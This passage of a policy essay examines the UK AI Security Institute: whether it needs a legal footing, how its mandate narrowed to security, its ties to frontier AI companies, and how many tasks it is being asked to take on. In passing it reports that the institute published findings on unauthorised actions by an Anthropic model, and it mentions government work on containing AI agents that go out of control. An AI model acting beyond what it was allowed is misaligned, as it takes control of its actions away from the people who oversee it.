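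So far AISI has had political support instead of legal protection. It has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. In a hearing on 30 November (transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it and called it a "global asset". This support may last for years, but nobody has yet seen what happens to AISI when a government finds its results inconvenient.

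### Proposals for a legal footing

Ministers have promised legislation before. In 2024 they were reportedly drafting a bill to make companies' safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which the government would fund but not run day to day. In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

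The most detailed proposal for AISI's status is *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change prepared with people from industry, academia and civil society. It recommends a law making AISI an independent technical body with three main tasks: improving the science of testing, promoting international standards, and supporting outside assessments of developers. The paper recommends against making AISI a regulator, on the grounds that companies would trust it less. IAPS makes the same prediction.

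The paper bases its case for independence partly on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British advisory body. The government meant to make the centre independent but never did. The paper says this made the centre less effective, but does not explain how that was measured. The paper's preferred model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. The guardian is independent of the health department by law and has no regulatory powers, which belong to the data protection regulator.

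Others want a body with enforcement powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning AISI into a regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its proposal places the regulator under the science department, which no longer exists. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain, as reported in Woollacott (2026), *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

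| Design | Example or proposal | What ministers could change without a new law | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside government | AISI today | Its tasks, leaders, budget and location | None |
| Technical body set up by law | *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*; South Korea's institute has a legal basis | Mainly its budget | None of its own |
| Regulator | ControlAI's proposal for AISI | Mainly its budget | Could enforce safety standards |

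The main objection to a new regulator is that AISI could lose its early access to American models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Guardian report that officials fear this. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that passing a law was "not as easy" a way to remove the risks as people suggested, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, disagrees and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

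A regulator would also be slower, because it would have to give companies a chance to respond and be ready to defend its decisions in court. AISI, by contrast, can tell OpenAI about a weakness and test the fix a week later. This is a good reason to keep the testers separate from the officials who punish companies, even if the two groups share information.

But Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing does not apply to a law that gives AISI a fixed purpose and an independent director but no power over companies. Such a law would give developers no new reason to keep their models out of Britain. South Korea has shown that a government can give an institute a legal basis without making it a regulator. Parliament could pass this law now, before it settles the question of enforcement.

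A law would not guarantee staffing. The EU's AI Office enforces one of the world's strictest AI laws, but its planned posts for 2027 still depend on the budget. Independence could also reduce AISI's influence in the private discussions that come before a decision, though an arm's-length body could still write to the prime minister, as AISI's directors did in November.

Incident reporting may be a smaller first step. The UK government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). If developers had to report, AISI could learn of incidents without relying on their goodwill. Ministers have not settled the details, though, and an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks said the duty's success depends on which organisations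 it covers and what counts as an incident.

### What factory inspection can teach

In a speech on 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

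The history also supports a point that Narayan did not make, which is that a basis in law helps an inspectorate last. The Factory Act 1833 created the inspectorate and gave inspectors the right to enter working mills and question the people there without the owner's agreement. The inspectorate lasted for more than a century before joining the Health and Safety Executive in the 1970s. Because it was established by law, ministers who lost interest in factory safety could not easily abolish it. The law was probably not the only reason for its long life, since factories remained dangerous and the public continued to want protection from them.

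AISI has the opposite problem to the early factory laws, because it has experts but no right of entry. A similar right would help it less than it helped factory inspectors. The owner of a mill in Lancashire or Yorkshire could hardly move it abroad to avoid an inspector, but OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in another country and can decline to sell them in Britain. An inspector could also see an unfenced machine or a child at work, while AISI may need months to build a test that reveals what a model can do. Factory inspection is therefore good evidence that laws need people to enforce them, but weak evidence that British powers would work on foreign companies.

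### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, 15 months after its launch, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government told it to stop working on bias and freedom of speech, and added a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

The change affected AISI's technical work less than the new name suggests. AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes tests covering hacking, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, and models acting on their own. In 2026, AISI was still testing models' hacking abilities and attacking their safeguards, and still funding alignment research.

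There is a reasonable case for the narrower mandate. AISI had a small staff, and other public bodies already dealt with discrimination. A body that investigates bias or political speech also attracts more partisan criticism than one that tests whether a model can break into a computer network. Dropping these subjects may therefore have helped AISI keep its support in both main parties and in Washington.

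The dropped subjects still matter. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists equality and non-discrimination among the key human rights that AI puts at risk, and describes existing regulation as fragmented. The government can no longer ask its best testers whether a frontier model treats people fairly. Five months before the renaming, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had warned against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security.

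The next change of mandate could affect AISI's core work of studying dangerous capabilities. A minister who saw AI mainly as a source of growth might have AISI spend its time helping companies adopt AI instead. Researchers who took a large pay cut to study dangerous capabilities would then have little reason to stay, and a later minister could not quickly rebuild the team.

Changes in leadership make such a shift easier. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer by May 2024, served under three prime ministers before leaving the full-time post in September 2026. Her long service gave AISI some continuity through the renaming. In the second half of 2026, however, AISI moved to a different department and got new directors, and Leung and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left their full-time roles. Nothing suggests that the departures had a political cause, but few of AISI's senior leaders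 can now explain to a new minister why the institute works as it does.

Parliament could reduce this risk by putting AISI's main purpose in law and requiring ministers to explain any major change to MPs. It could also appoint directors for fixed terms that end in different years. The law would have to be fairly general, because one written in 2024 might have required tests of chatbots and left out agents. The 2024 position paper recommends leaving such technical details to expert bodies, which can revise them without a new act.

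### Ties to the companies

AISI hired some of its first leaders, including Irving and Leung, from the companies it now tests. Staff can also leave for those companies, though there seems to be no public count of how many do. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Von Knebel found that research on regulators in other fields is mixed on whether this happens, so the worry is reasonable but unproven for AI.

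AISI sees prototypes and known weaknesses that it cannot publish, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has been tough enough. On 30 November Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect the public, but others may protect only a company's reputation, and readers cannot tell them apart.

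There is a case for such ties, because a government cannot learn how frontier models work without talking to the people who build them. AISI has also published findings that embarrassed its partners, such as the unauthorised actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a body captured by those partners would be unlikely to do that.

Burnham's account to MPs supports both sides of the argument about industry capture. He said that his four guardrails came partly from conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. The industry therefore seems to have asked for rules, whereas critics usually expect captured governments to weaken them. But companies can gain from helping to write the rules they will have to follow. One of Burnham's proposals is that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. They would see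 far more than a visiting tester, but would also be more likely to adopt the views of the people they worked with.

The money involved is growing. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together pledged a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is spending £100 million on it, so the companies could provide two-thirds of its resources if the credits are counted at face value. HM Treasury called the credits "a vote of confidence" in British leadership.

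The credits do not go to AISI, so the conflict of interest is less direct than if the companies paid for their own evaluations. The laboratory would probably have needed frontier models anyway, and taxpayers would otherwise have had to pay for access. Having two donors also gives each less influence. No one has shown that the pledge has affected a British decision about either company.

Dependence is the more immediate problem. If the laboratory's scientists build their software around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, replacing those models could be slow and expensive. The public versions may also block some requests needed for biological research, and the scientists would then need the companies' permission to use less restricted ones. The companies cannot fully guarantee access either. During the American export-control order of June 2026, credits for Anthropic's two most advanced models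 would have been useless. The Treasury presented the same package as a way to cut Britain's dependence on other countries.

The government could deal with much of this by publishing the terms of the credits, including how long they last and whether the donor companies can withdraw them. It could also keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute and bar anyone who manages the credits from decisions about those companies' models.

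A compulsory fee would be a better way for companies to fund public work than gifts, because they would have to pay even after an unwelcome result, whereas they can decide not to renew a gift. The 2024 position paper sees a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, which are normal in many regulated sectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a frontier AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that American brokers fund and that supervises them. An industry that pays for a regulator may expect a say in running it, so a British fee should go to a public body whose leaders the companies do not choose.

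### Too many jobs

AISI's success has brought it more work. In October 2026 the government asked it to help the NCSC and the culture department find ways to contain AI agents that go out of control. Narayan also said AISI would play a significant role in shaping technical standards, and suggested that Britain could develop new expertise in verifying AI. In November Burnham offered AISI's help to other countries. These tasks add to its work testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

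Others would like it to do still more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test AI systems and check claims about them. The industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and a government plan from 2025 estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They suggest three ways for AISI to help:

- It could develop Inspect into a standard tool for the whole industry.
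- It could help set requirements for companies that test AI in critical infrastructure, while the UK Accreditation Service certifies those that meet them.
- It could research how to identify AI agents and trace what they do, along with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research.

But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They advise it against becoming a research funder or leading the public sector's use of AI. AISI is close to doing both, because it already gives out millions of pounds in grants and since July has belonged to the department that leads AI adoption in the civil service.

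A simple illustration shows how quickly new tasks could use up its staff. Suppose standards, incident response, verification, help for other countries and assurance each took six of AISI's 100 or so technical staff:

5 tasks × 6 people = 30 people

That would leave about 70 for testing and research. The loss could be greater than it sounds, because ministers would probably want the most experienced people, who are needed to design difficult tests, to advise foreign governments and write standards. The extra £120 million in the Budget will help, but AISI has to find and train new staff before they can replace the experts who have moved.

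Everyone turns to AISI partly because the rest of government has so little expertise. According to the position paper, as of 2024 the government had set aside £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade and only £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills. If the health and finance regulators had a few good testers of their own, they could adapt AISI's methods without asking its staff to do the work. Other organisations could also take over jobs that need less knowledge of frontier models, as the UK Accreditation Service would do under Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan.

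The position paper goes further and says AISI should mainly develop standards, leaving much of the testing to developers and private firms. This would save time, but AISI would gradually come to base its standards on other people's experience of testing. AISI would also need rules for dealing with the assurance industry, since a body that helps British testing firms win contracts might be reluctant to criticise their work.

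AISI could protect its testing by reserving a fixed share of technical staff for it, perhaps two-thirds, and publishing how many people work on each task. Ministers could still ask for something new, but they would have to either provide more people or say which existing work should stop. Listing AISI's main tasks in law would strengthen the position of its directors, who currently have little besides their own authority to help them refuse a prime minister.
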